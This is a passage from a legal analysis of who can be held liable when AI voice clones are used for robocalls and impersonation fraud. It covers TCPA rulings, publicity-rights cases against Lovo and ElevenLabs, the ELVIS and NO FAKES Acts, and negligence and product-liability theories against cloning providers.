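In the criminal case, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Eleven counts of each kind went to trial, and a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). Kramer admitted organizing the calls, but his lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party hadn't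 sanctioned the primary, and that the message never named Biden, who wasn't a declared candidate. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC.

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo and the two calling companies under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and state election law. All three voters had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire still let them sue, because under the TCPA the unwanted call is itself an injury. A fraud claim, by contrast, normally requires proof that somebody believed the lie.

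Voice Broadcasting and Life settled in May 2025. The court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) requires them to get a signed statement for every caller ID, have an employee listen to each recording before the calls go out, and drop any client who uses a false number or a threatening message. It doesn't require them to pay the plaintiffs. Kramer never appeared in court. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) to the district judge proposed $7,500 for each voter, with $1,500 from the tripled TCPA award and the rest from state law. The court entered judgment against him that November, and the League of Women Voters reports that the judgment included damages and a permanent injunction.

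Enforcement targeted the person who ordered the calls and the companies that handled them. Lingo, the only party that agreed to pay the FCC, had a specific duty to vouch honestly for caller ID, and the FCC could prove the breach from call records. None of the laws in the case put a comparable duty on the company that generated the voice. Staff at the calling companies must therefore now listen for deceptive recordings, even though a hosted cloning service has the script and the speaker's voice before any calling company does.

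### When a company counts as the caller

The TCPA applies to whoever "makes" a call to a mobile phone or "initiates" one to a home line, but it defines neither word. In a 2013 ruling involving the satellite television company Dish Network, the FCC decided that a person initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place" it. Having "some role, however minor, in the causal chain" is generally not enough. A business that gets others to call on its behalf can still be liable under ordinary agency law. The *Report and Recommendation* relied on agency law against Kramer, who never dialled a number himself.

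In 2015, the FCC added that a company can also be liable if it was "so involved" in placing a specific call that the law should treat it as the initiator. Knowingly letting clients use its calling platform for unlawful purposes counts particularly against a company, as does willfully helping them display fraudulent numbers.

Voice Broadcasting and Life argued in the New Hampshire suit that they had not initiated the calls. Even assuming they were right, the judge refused to dismiss the claim. Voice Broadcasting had allegedly known the message well enough to suggest adding a sentence that told people to call the false number if they wanted no more calls.

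That sentence also weakened the defendants' other defence. Political calls to landlines can be exempt from the consent rule, but they must still offer an automated way to opt out, and the private number of someone who had no part in the calls does not meet that requirement. On the question of knowledge, the judge cited a Florida case in which a carrier kept connecting fraudulent calls after receiving about 250 notices about them.

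A provider that only generates audio would be hard to treat as the caller, because it doesn't control whom the customer calls, when, or from what number. Even knowing that the customer is dishonest might not be enough, because the FCC's two examples concern companies that place calls or disguise their origin. Agency law doesn't make the provider liable either, since a fraudster isn't calling on its behalf.

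A plaintiff would have the strongest case against a hosted service that learned of a particular robocall campaign and kept making recordings for it. A court might find such a service "so involved" in the calls, but that would go further than the cases the New Hampshire judge relied on, which were about companies that placed or carried calls. The publisher of an open-weight model would be even harder to hold liable, because it doesn't know that the recording exists.

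The provider's legal position changes if it also sells automated calling. Suppose a customer uploads a voice, a script and a list of numbers, and the company's system generates the speech and dials. Voice Broadcasting did something close to this, and the FCC wrote that it had "initiated" the 9,581 calls. If a court found that the provider's system physically placed the customer's calls, the plaintiffs would not have to prove that the provider knew about the deception. At $500 per call, damages for 9,581 calls would be about $4.8 million, or $14.4 million if tripled.

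The company would reply that the customer made the calls, because the customer chose the call list and started the campaign. The company's knowledge would then matter a good deal. It would have a harder time claiming ignorance than a seller of sound files, because it would hold the script, the caller ID and any complaints in one place.

Some services fall in between because they generate speech live during calls made through the customer's own phone account. The provider doesn't dial, but it produces each sentence while the victim is on the line, which ties it more closely to a specific call than selling a finished recording would. A court could reasonably rule either way.

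One company could face heavy TCPA damages for its calling product and almost none for its cloning tool, even if both use the same model. The fixed damages also suit mass campaigns much better than distress calls, which a fraudster makes one at a time on an ordinary phone.

### FCC rulings after McLaughlin

The 2024 ruling on AI voices and the test for who initiates a call are both the FCC's readings of the Act. Seven federal appeals courts used to require trial judges to follow such readings, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). They did so because the Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to review FCC orders. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that view by 6 votes to 3. It held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect"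 (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*).

The ruling on AI voices will probably survive this, because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and a judge could reach that conclusion without the FCC's help. The test for who initiates a call is easier to challenge, because the words "so involved" come from the FCC and not from Congress. A calling platform can now argue that "initiate" means to place the call. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court gives courts wide latitude to disregard FCC guidance* warns that older decisions based on FCC guidance may lose some of their force.

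The New Hampshire order on the calling companies is one of these decisions. It quotes the 2015 ruling at length and came three months before *McLaughlin*. The October 2025 recommendation against Kramer relied on that order and did not discuss *McLaughlin* in its TCPA analysis, but Kramer had defaulted and so did not raise the point. Liability through agency is safer because it comes from general common law. A judge is also free to read the Act more broadly than the FCC did, though "make" and "initiate" are hard to apply to a company that only generates audio.

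The FCC had also proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call, as then chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel noted in her statement on the Kramer penalty. By June 2025, Ramer reported, the agency was showing signs of a shift toward looser regulation. The proposed duty would fall on callers, not voice-cloning providers, and a fraudster posing as someone's daughter would not disclose that the voice is synthetic.

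## Claims by the person whose voice was copied

A person whose voice was cloned can sue over the copying itself, regardless of who placed the fraudulent call or whether anyone sent money. The main basis for such a claim is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. This right comes from state law and varies a good deal between states. California recognizes it in both statute and case law, while New York recognizes it only in statute.

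### Singers and their imitators

Long before software could copy a voice, courts applied this right to imitated voices. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance", a song she had recorded, in a car commercial. Her agent refused. The agency, which had permission to use the song, then hired one of Midler's former backing singers, told her to sound as much like Midler as she could, and broadcast the result.

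In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that California's common law forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler could therefore sue, even though California's statute covered only a person's actual voice.

Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, won a similar case over a Doritos radio advertisement that used an imitation of his gravelly singing. The jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the copying of his voice, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Part of the compensation was for distress, which suggests that a speaker who has lost no money could still recover damages.

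The Midler and Waits cases establish that imitating a voice can create liability even if the imitation contains none of the original sound, as is true of a clone. However, they protect widely known voices, and most people whose voices are cloned for fake distress calls to relatives aren't famous. The defendants had also chosen whose voice to copy and used it to sell their own goods. A voice-cloning provider is more like the singers hired to imitate the voices their customers requested, and neither Midler nor Waits sued the singer.

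### Whether a scam call is a commercial use

Under California's common law, the speaker must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this harmed her. Under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, she must show that the defendant used her voice in New York for advertising or trade without her written consent. The New York statute protects any living person, famous or not.

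The commercial element is hard to meet in a fraud case. In *Opinion and Order* (2025), a ruling in a case against the voice company Lovo, federal judge Oetken explains that New York courts treat a use as advertising if it solicits customers for a particular product or service, and as trade if it would draw business to the firm. A man who phones one mother to demand a ransom does neither, but a fraudster who uses a celebrity's cloned voice to pitch an investment is plainly soliciting customers. California's common law is wider, because the defendant's advantage can be commercial "or otherwise", so the $5,400 qualifies. A claim there is more likely to fail on *Midler*'s requirement that the speaker's voice be widely known.

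The fraudster is usually out of reach, so the speaker would rather sue the provider. She must then show that the provider itself used her voice, not just its customer. A hosted service seems to use her voice, since it takes in her recording and produces speech in her voice for a fee. The company would reply that the customer chose the voice, and that the voice drew no business to the company because the customer brought it with him. That reply is strong under New York's definition, but a court could still decide that a company selling the ability to copy any voice is trading on all of them. The publisher of an open-weight model never receives the recording, so it is hard to see how it used her voice.

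The speaker is in a better position on consent because New York law requires her own written agreement. A box ticked by the customer shows only that the customer claims she agreed.

### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. According to their complaint, an anonymous user of the freelance site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings that would be used only for internal, academic research. Lovo's lawyers later identified the user as a Lovo employee. Another user, who the actors say was a Lovo co-founder, paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, and told her nobody outside would hear them.

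In July 2023 the actors, Lehrman and Sage, heard a podcast narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo had been offering subscribers his cloned voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned", that sales of them were negligible, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors dispute that Lovo removed them.

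The actors sued Lovo in May 2024. On 10 July 2025 the judge decided which of their claims could go ahead. At that stage he had to treat the complaint as true, so he didn't decide whether Lovo had done what the actors alleged.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A clone is a use of the actor's voice, even under an invented name |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it allegedly lacked |
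| Breach of contract | Survived | Messages on Fiverr limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Copyright: Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly played part of it to investors and in online videos |
| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: cloned speech, by Lovo or subscribers | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording doesn't cover new sounds that imitate it |
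| Trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a sign of who made it |
| Trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo sold the voices as clones, and the law doesn't cover false claims about licensing |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and alleged no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

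The Civil Rights Law ruling matters most for cloning. Lovo argued that the older law did not cover replicas of living people, because New York had passed a separate provision on digital replicas of dead performers. Oetken rejected this argument. New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in Lindsay Lohan's case against a video game company, that a computer-generated image can be a person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to add living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also thought AI copying might be worse than older kinds, because a clone made from a short clip can be used to say anything, indefinitely.

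Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. New York allows one year from first publication, and Lovo had publicized both clones well before May 2023. But republishing the material starts a new one-year period, and Oetken found it plausible that the software did so each time it produced a new clip. Under that reasoning, a hosted service that keeps a customer's saved voice could face a new claim whenever it generates more speech.

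The copyright statute lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, and Oetken applied that rule to software as well as to human mimics. Copyright law therefore gives almost nothing to a speaker whose clone says new words, even if she owns the recording that the fraudster copied.

Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet called the opinion "a useful map" in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), but added that she might not agree with every detail. The decision came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

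The actors then amended their training claim. Lovo again asked the court to dismiss it in a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and completed its argument on 31 October with a *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The training dispute matters to voice actors but hardly to somebody whose voice a fraudster copied from a phone video, because the developer had normally finished training the model before anyone uploaded the clip.

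### Vacker v. ElevenLabs

A similar case against ElevenLabs ended without a ruling on the main questions. Two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, and three other plaintiffs sued the company in Delaware in August 2024. The narrators said ElevenLabs had cloned their voices without consent or payment and let customers use the clones for free under the names "Bella" and "Adam", according to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024). They claimed misappropriation, violation of their publicity rights, and violation of copyright rules against breaking digital locks and removing ownership information.

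The parties settled after mediation in August 2025. *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they’ve reached a settlement* (2025), a post on the lawsuit-tracking site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted it as the first settlement among 48 copyright suits against AI companies. In the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), the plaintiffs gave up the right to bring the same claims again, and each side paid its own legal costs. The settlement shows that a provider can have reason to end such a case, but it sets no precedent for other speakers.

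### Voices the company sells and voices the customer brings

In both lawsuits, a company allegedly obtained the recordings, cloned the voices and offered them to everyone in its own catalogue. In an impersonation fraud, the customer usually supplies the recording, and the company may never learn whose voice it is. Most of the claims that survived in *Lovo* don't apply in that situation.

Suppose that the call to Deborah Del Mastro did use a clone of her daughter's voice from a hosted service, and that New York law applied. The daughter had no contract with the service. The two actors could use the consumer protection law because Lovo was allegedly taking their customers, but the daughter doesn't sell her voice. Sage's copyright claim survived because Lovo allegedly played her actual recording in public, which a service that turns a clip into new speech normally doesn't do. The copyright in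 a family video also usually belongs to whoever filmed it.

The remaining claim is under the Civil Rights Law, where the difficulty is again showing that the voice was used for advertising or trade. Lovo had allegedly used the actors' clones in advertisements, tutorials and promotional articles, and Lehrman's clone was the software's default voice. A service that only processes an upload doesn't use the voice in any of these ways.

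Two points in Oetken's opinion would help the daughter. He wrote that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under the same sections as Lovo, so a customer's use of a voice doesn't rule out use by the company. He also warned against a reading that would let companies take people's identities "without restraint". She would still have to meet the trade requirement, but these points make it harder for a provider to argue that only the customer is responsible.

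The person whose voice was copied would be in a stronger position if she found the company providing the service and told it to stop. If it kept generating her voice, it could no longer claim not to know whose voice it was. New York allows extra damages for knowing use, and a court can order the company to stop. Such an order would do little against the publisher of an open-weight model.

### Tennessee's law on cloning tools

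Some newer statutes apply to the tool itself, which could spare the speaker the argument over who used her voice. The first prominent example was Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024. The music industry backed the Act, but it protects everyone, and it covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It also makes a company liable for supplying technology whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's voice or likeness without authorization.

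It is unclear whether that phrase covers a general cloning service. The service's main function is to produce the voices of identifiable people, so if it never checks whether they agreed, a speaker can argue that it works without authorization by design. The company would answer that unauthorized copying must be the main purpose or function, and that most of its customers clone their own voice or that of an actor they have paid. The company's reading seems more natural, since otherwise the law would cover nearly every voice-cloning product sold in Tennessee. Even so, a service with no consent check would be harder to defend than one that could show its customers had permission.

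An open-weight model such as Qwen3-TTS does much the same thing as a hosted service. Neither its publisher nor the speaker can show how people use it, but its documentation and licence are likely to describe lawful uses. By contrast, the Act clearly covers somebody who trains a model on one singer's recordings and posts it online under the singer's name without permission. Such a model is much closer to what the music industry feared than a tool that accepts any voice.

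### The NO FAKES Act

Congress is considering a national right of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let individuals control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated copy that people can readily identify as a particular person. Everyone would have this right, and it would continue after death, for up to 70 years if the heirs keep using it.

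The bill would create two kinds of liability. One is for making an unauthorized replica available to the public. The other is for supplying a tool that meets any one of these tests:

- its maker designed it primarily to produce unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals"
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from producing them
- the supplier markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with somebody who does.

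The structure closely follows a 1998 copyright law against tools for breaking digital locks. The words "specifically identified" apply to all three tests, so most general cloning products fall outside them. A service that accepts any clip isn't designed for any particular person, so it would fall outside the tests even if many of its customers were fraudsters, as long as it also had substantial honest uses and wasn't advertised for copying named people. The same goes for a general open-weight model. The tests would cover a website selling "the voice of" a named singer without permission, or a downloadable model built for that one voice.

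The bill would also protect a company whose product falls outside the three tests from direct and secondary liability for a replica that somebody else makes public using that product. This protection matters more than the tests, because it would stop a speaker from arguing that a general-purpose provider had contributed to a customer's violation.

Even if a tool met the tests, the speaker would have to show that the supplier knew what the tool was or deliberately avoided knowing, which is a more demanding standard than constructive knowledge. For certain online services, knowledge would instead depend on a formal notice or a court order. A website that hosts models uploaded by other people could generally avoid liability by taking down a single-voice model once it received a proper notice. A publisher that isn't an online service could avoid liability by removing the model as soon as practical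 after it learned of the problem.

A company that supplied a prohibited tool would generally owe either $25,000 per product or the injured party's actual losses plus the company's profits, whichever is larger. An online service that had made no good-faith effort to meet its duties under the bill could owe $750,000 per product. The speaker could also obtain a court order and, if the conduct was willful, punitive damages. Labelling the voice as AI-generated would not be a defence.

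The liability for replicas also fits private calls poorly because it concerns public display, distribution, transmission or communication. A call to one person is hard to describe as public, though a robocall to thousands might qualify. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's lead sponsors, said that AI shouldn't "give scammers and online predators a free pass" (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). But the bill would help more against a fake celebrity endorsement on a public website than against a private call.

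Senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, still raised free-speech concerns. The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on 24 June. One amendment protects people who make a voice that resembles a real person's purely by coincidence, if that person isn't publicly known or the voice has no commercial value. To become law, the bill still has to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

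### Other state laws and federal pre-emption

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* notes that speakers have to rely on state publicity laws until Congress acts. Several states have recently updated these laws to cover digital replicas, and the change in Illinois is the most relevant to providers. Since January 2025, Illinois's publicity law has covered unauthorized digital replicas, and it can apply to a company that materially contributes to someone else's violation after learning of it. A hosted service that ignored a speaker's complaint could therefore be liable, but a publisher that only released a model and had no further contact with the user probably would not be.

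Other legal changes matter less for providers. California's two laws of January 2025 deal with performers' contracts and replicas of dead celebrities. Arkansas extended its publicity law to AI-generated voices and likenesses in 2025. That year Pennsylvania made it a crime to create or circulate a forged digital likeness, including a voice, with intent to defraud or injure, but this law is mainly aimed at fraudsters. In December 2025, New York added protection for dead performers and required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers from June 2026. The disclosure rule covers invented people, so it does not help a person whose voice was copied.

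The sponsors' summary of the NO FAKES Act, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects. The bill's text is narrower. It would displace state claims about a digital replica "in an expressive work" but keep any claim that already existed on 2 January 2025, including claims against suppliers of cloning tools. The ELVIS Act, the Illinois changes and the New York law applied in *Lovo* would therefore survive. A later state law on ransom calls could also survive, since those calls are probably not expressive works.

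There have also been broader attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The amendment came from Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, the state that passed the ELVIS Act. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. In court, the ELVIS Act's clause on tools would be an easier target than the ordinary right of publicity, which is much older than AI, because the clause applies directly to companies that supply the technology.

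### Why the defrauded person usually has no claim

All these laws protect the person whose voice was copied. New York lets a person sue a defendant who used their voice. The NO FAKES Act would give the right to sue to the individual or whoever holds rights in the voice, to a minor's parent or guardian, and in some cases to a recording artist's label. Del Mastro fits none of these descriptions, because the voice was her 37-year-old daughter's. If the daughter had been a child, Del Mastro could have sued as her parent, but the claim would still have been about the child's voice.

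The daughter can't simply claim the $5,400 for the person who sent it, either. Damages under these laws compensate the speaker for her own harm, such as distress or the value of the use, and the daughter didn't send the money. She also couldn't transfer the claim by assigning her voice rights, because the federal bill would forbid assigning them during her lifetime. The same problem arises in business fraud, as in the $108 million law firm case, where the managing partner's voice was copied but the lost money wasn't necessarily his.

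Sometimes the person whose voice was copied is also the person defrauded. If a fraudster uses a clone of a bank customer's voice to get past the bank's telephone security and empty the account, the customer would be the right person to bring the claim, and the stolen money would be their own loss. They would still have to show that the provider used the voice commercially or supplied a prohibited tool.

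## Negligence and product liability claims by the person who lost money

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whose voice the software copied. A defendant that failed to take reasonable care has to pay for the harm that followed, so in principle Deborah Del Mastro could sue a provider for the $5,400 she lost. She could also try a product liability claim, which is more about the software's design than the company's conduct.

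No defrauded person appears to have sued a voice-cloning provider for negligence or product liability. The personal injury firm Ben Crump Law advertises for such clients and lists negligence among the possible claims, but it names no case. One victim's family instead sued to reverse the sale of her home. A fraudster posing as the actor Steve Burton had used AI-generated video and speech to persuade the Southern California woman that they were in love. She sent him at least $81,304 and sold the home for $350,000, according to Bureau of AI's *Scammer used AI deepfakes of 'General Hospital' star Steve Burton*. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained about the voice-cloning company Speechify to regulators, not to a court. The law therefore has to be inferred from cases about other products.

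### Duty to a stranger

The plaintiff must first show that the provider owed her a duty of care. American law generally imposes no duty to control other people or to protect a stranger from them. The main exception is a special relationship, such as the one between a hospital and a patient in its custody. A software company rarely has such a relationship with the people its customers phone.

The victim's best reply is that the provider helped create the danger rather than merely failing to prevent it. That argument succeeded at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case that Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, killed himself. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway found no authority for the special relationship that Garcia claimed, but she let the negligence claim proceed because, under Florida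 law, a defendant whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if it is in a position to control the risk.

A hosted cloning service would have trouble denying that it controlled the risk or that it could foresee the fraud. It can refuse customers, and impersonation fraud is well known in the industry. The Consumer Federation of America notes that losses reported to the FBI from government impersonation alone rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025. The publisher of an open-weight model can foresee the fraud just as well, but it loses control of the model on release, so a plaintiff would have to argue that it controlled the risk when it chose to publish.

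Courts in other states are less receptive to these claims. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns to take care in how they marketed their guns, because there were too many possible plaintiffs and the link between manufacturer and shooting was too indirect. The court left room for a different result on stronger evidence about where the guns came from, which suggests that a provider that had received specific warnings would be more likely to be held liable than one that knew only the statistics.

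A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 relies on a specific warning of this kind. She alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that the company knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it suspended his account when it first learned of the situation. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge ordered the company to keep the account locked temporarily and to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable, but a fraud victim who knew which voice-cloning service to sue could ask for similar records.

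Without such a warning, a cloning service would probably make the same argument OpenAI makes about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Breach and the cost of a precaution

The plaintiff must then show that the provider took less care than a reasonable company would. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A precaution is due when

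B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

The obvious precaution for a cloning service is consent verification. The service could, for example, ask the speaker to read out a random sentence and compare the recording with the uploaded clip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this check costs $1 per new voice, including the business lost when honest customers give up, and that fraudsters use one new voice in every 10,000 to commit a successful fraud, with an average loss of $20,000. The expected loss per voice is 1/10,000 × $20,000, or $2, so the check looks worthwhile.

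The cost of the check should be compared only with the loss it prevents, since it won't stop every fraud.

| Effect of the check (invented figures) | Frauds prevented | Loss prevented per voice | Due at a cost of $1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops every fraudster | 100% | $2.00 | Yes |
| Stops 80%, and they all give up | 80% | $1.60 | Yes |
| Stops 80%, but half of those succeed with another tool | 40% | $0.80 | No |
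| Stops 80%, but three-quarters of those succeed with another tool | 20% | $0.40 | No |

The check works equally well in the last three rows. Those rows differ in how many fraudsters find another way, which depends mostly on how good the free models are. On these figures, due care requires the check only if it prevents more than half of the frauds.

The results also depend on the assumed cost of the check and the average loss. A check that cost 25 cents would be due in every row. The $20,000 average may leave out very rare, very large losses, like the $108 million transfer in the law firm case. If each new voice carried a 1-in-50-million chance of a $100 million loss, the expected loss would rise by $2. The check would then prevent $1.60 of loss per voice in the third row and become due, but it would prevent only $0.80 in the fourth and still not be due.

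A provider would want the court to consider that fraudsters it turns away can use another service. The plaintiff would answer that if each careless company could point to the next one, none would have to be careful. Hand's own opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) gives her some support. He held a tugboat owner responsible for lacking working radios even though most of the industry didn't carry them. On that reasoning, a cloning service can't defend relying on a ticked consent box merely because most of its competitors do the same. But a radio would have warned the tug's crew of the storm no matter what other tugs did, while a consent check prevents less fraud if fraudsters can switch to a service without one. I expect courts to struggle with this point.

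### Causation through somebody else's crime

Each plaintiff must also prove that the check would more likely than not have prevented her own loss. In the third row of the table, a check would prevent 40 of every 100 frauds, yet all 100 victims would lose in court because each fraudster would probably have succeeded anyway. If the check cost 25 cents, the company would be negligent but owe nothing. Some states compensate people for a lost chance, but mainly in medical malpractice cases. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence about her own fraudster, such as logs showing that he had tried other tools and failed.

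A plaintiff who can't identify which tool the fraudster used might turn to market-share liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman seek damages from several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, in proportion to their sales. That worked because the companies had all made the same drug. The theory would be harder to apply to voice cloning, because services differ in their safeguards and a free model has no sales to count.

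Even a plaintiff who can identify the tool faces the argument that the fraudster's deliberate crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. The usual answer is a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, that a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if its likelihood made the defendant's conduct careless. This rule fits voice cloning well because the main reason to check for consent is that a customer might misuse the voice.

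OpenAI is testing a similar defence in the Florida State University cases. It argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A ruling for OpenAI would help cloning providers, but plaintiffs could distinguish it by arguing that facts are available from many sources, whereas a cloning service creates the imitation of a daughter's voice that deceives her mother.

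The plaintiff's own carelessness can also reduce the award in most states. Jurors would probably forgive a mother who thought her daughter was in danger more readily than a finance department that skipped its usual call-back.

### The economic loss rule

The biggest obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which a negligent defendant generally doesn't have to pay for a purely financial loss, one that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property. Del Mastro lost money but had no injury or property damage that would take the claim outside the rule.

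One purpose of the economic loss rule is to limit liability. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could recover. A fraud victim can argue that her case is different because the fraudster used the cloned voice to target her directly, and her bank records show exactly what she lost. The provider would reply that liability would still be too broad, because anyone with a phone could be defrauded and sue.

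California makes exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work on the building had cost it business, although the two had no contract. The court considered how far the work was meant to affect the restaurant, how foreseeable and certain the harm was, how closely the contractor's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would prevent future harm. Del Mastro would do well on foreseeability and certainty but badly on the first factor, because a cloning service sells to customers in general and its transactions are not meant to affect her.

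*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a Pennsylvania case, is a more promising comparison. Criminals stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees from a medical centre's computers and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees sue their employer in negligence for their financial losses. It held that the duty to protect the data didn't depend on a contract, and that the hackers' crime didn't remove it. But the employer had required its staff to provide the data. A cloning service holds a recording of the daughter and nothing from the mother, so the case helps the daughter, whose financial loss is smaller.

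Courts have also disagreed about whether a bank must verify an applicant's identity to protect people who aren't its customers. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), South Carolina's Supreme Court refused to let a man sue banks that had issued credit cards to an impostor in his name, because foreseeable harm alone didn't create a duty. In *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007), a federal judge in Tennessee allowed a claim that a bank should have verified an application before issuing a card. A plaintiff suing a voice-cloning provider would want a similar ruling about consent checks.

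Much therefore depends on the choice of state. Florida's Supreme Court confined the economic loss rule to product liability in *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), so a negligence claim there would avoid the rule but still face the arguments about duty and causation.

A plaintiff can also avoid the rule by showing bodily harm. If a parent had a heart attack during a fake kidnapping call, the rule wouldn't bar a claim for the hospital bills. Recovering the ransom would still be doubtful, because the heart attack didn't cause the payment. It is harder to recover for distress alone. California lets people sue over the shock of watching a close relative get hurt, but Del Mastro's daughter was safe at work.

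### Design defect and failure to warn

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective, but not that the provider was careless. Many states extend this liability to bystanders, so she doesn't have to be the provider's customer. The economic loss rule still applies, even in Florida.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits a chatbot that harms its own user better than a cloning tool that did what the fraudster wanted. Under the second, the risk-utility test, courts weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. Many states also require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*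 (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

For a hosted service, the alternative design would be the same service with consent verification. A plaintiff could point to competitors that already require more than a ticked box as good evidence that this is practical. She would still need to show that verification would have prevented her loss, which is difficult if the fraudster could have switched to another tool.

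An open-weight publisher could include a consent check in the code that runs its model, but a user could delete it. Publishing a model with a fixed set of voices and withholding the part that copies new ones would be harder to circumvent. The publisher would argue that this is a different product rather than a safer version of the same one, and a court might well agree.

Failure to warn is the weaker claim because the fraudster already knows what he is doing, and the person he calls never sees the website or its warnings. Garcia could say that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, but Del Mastro had no such choice to make.

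### How courts have treated AI software

All of this assumes that the software is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability covers language models. In *Garcia*, Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

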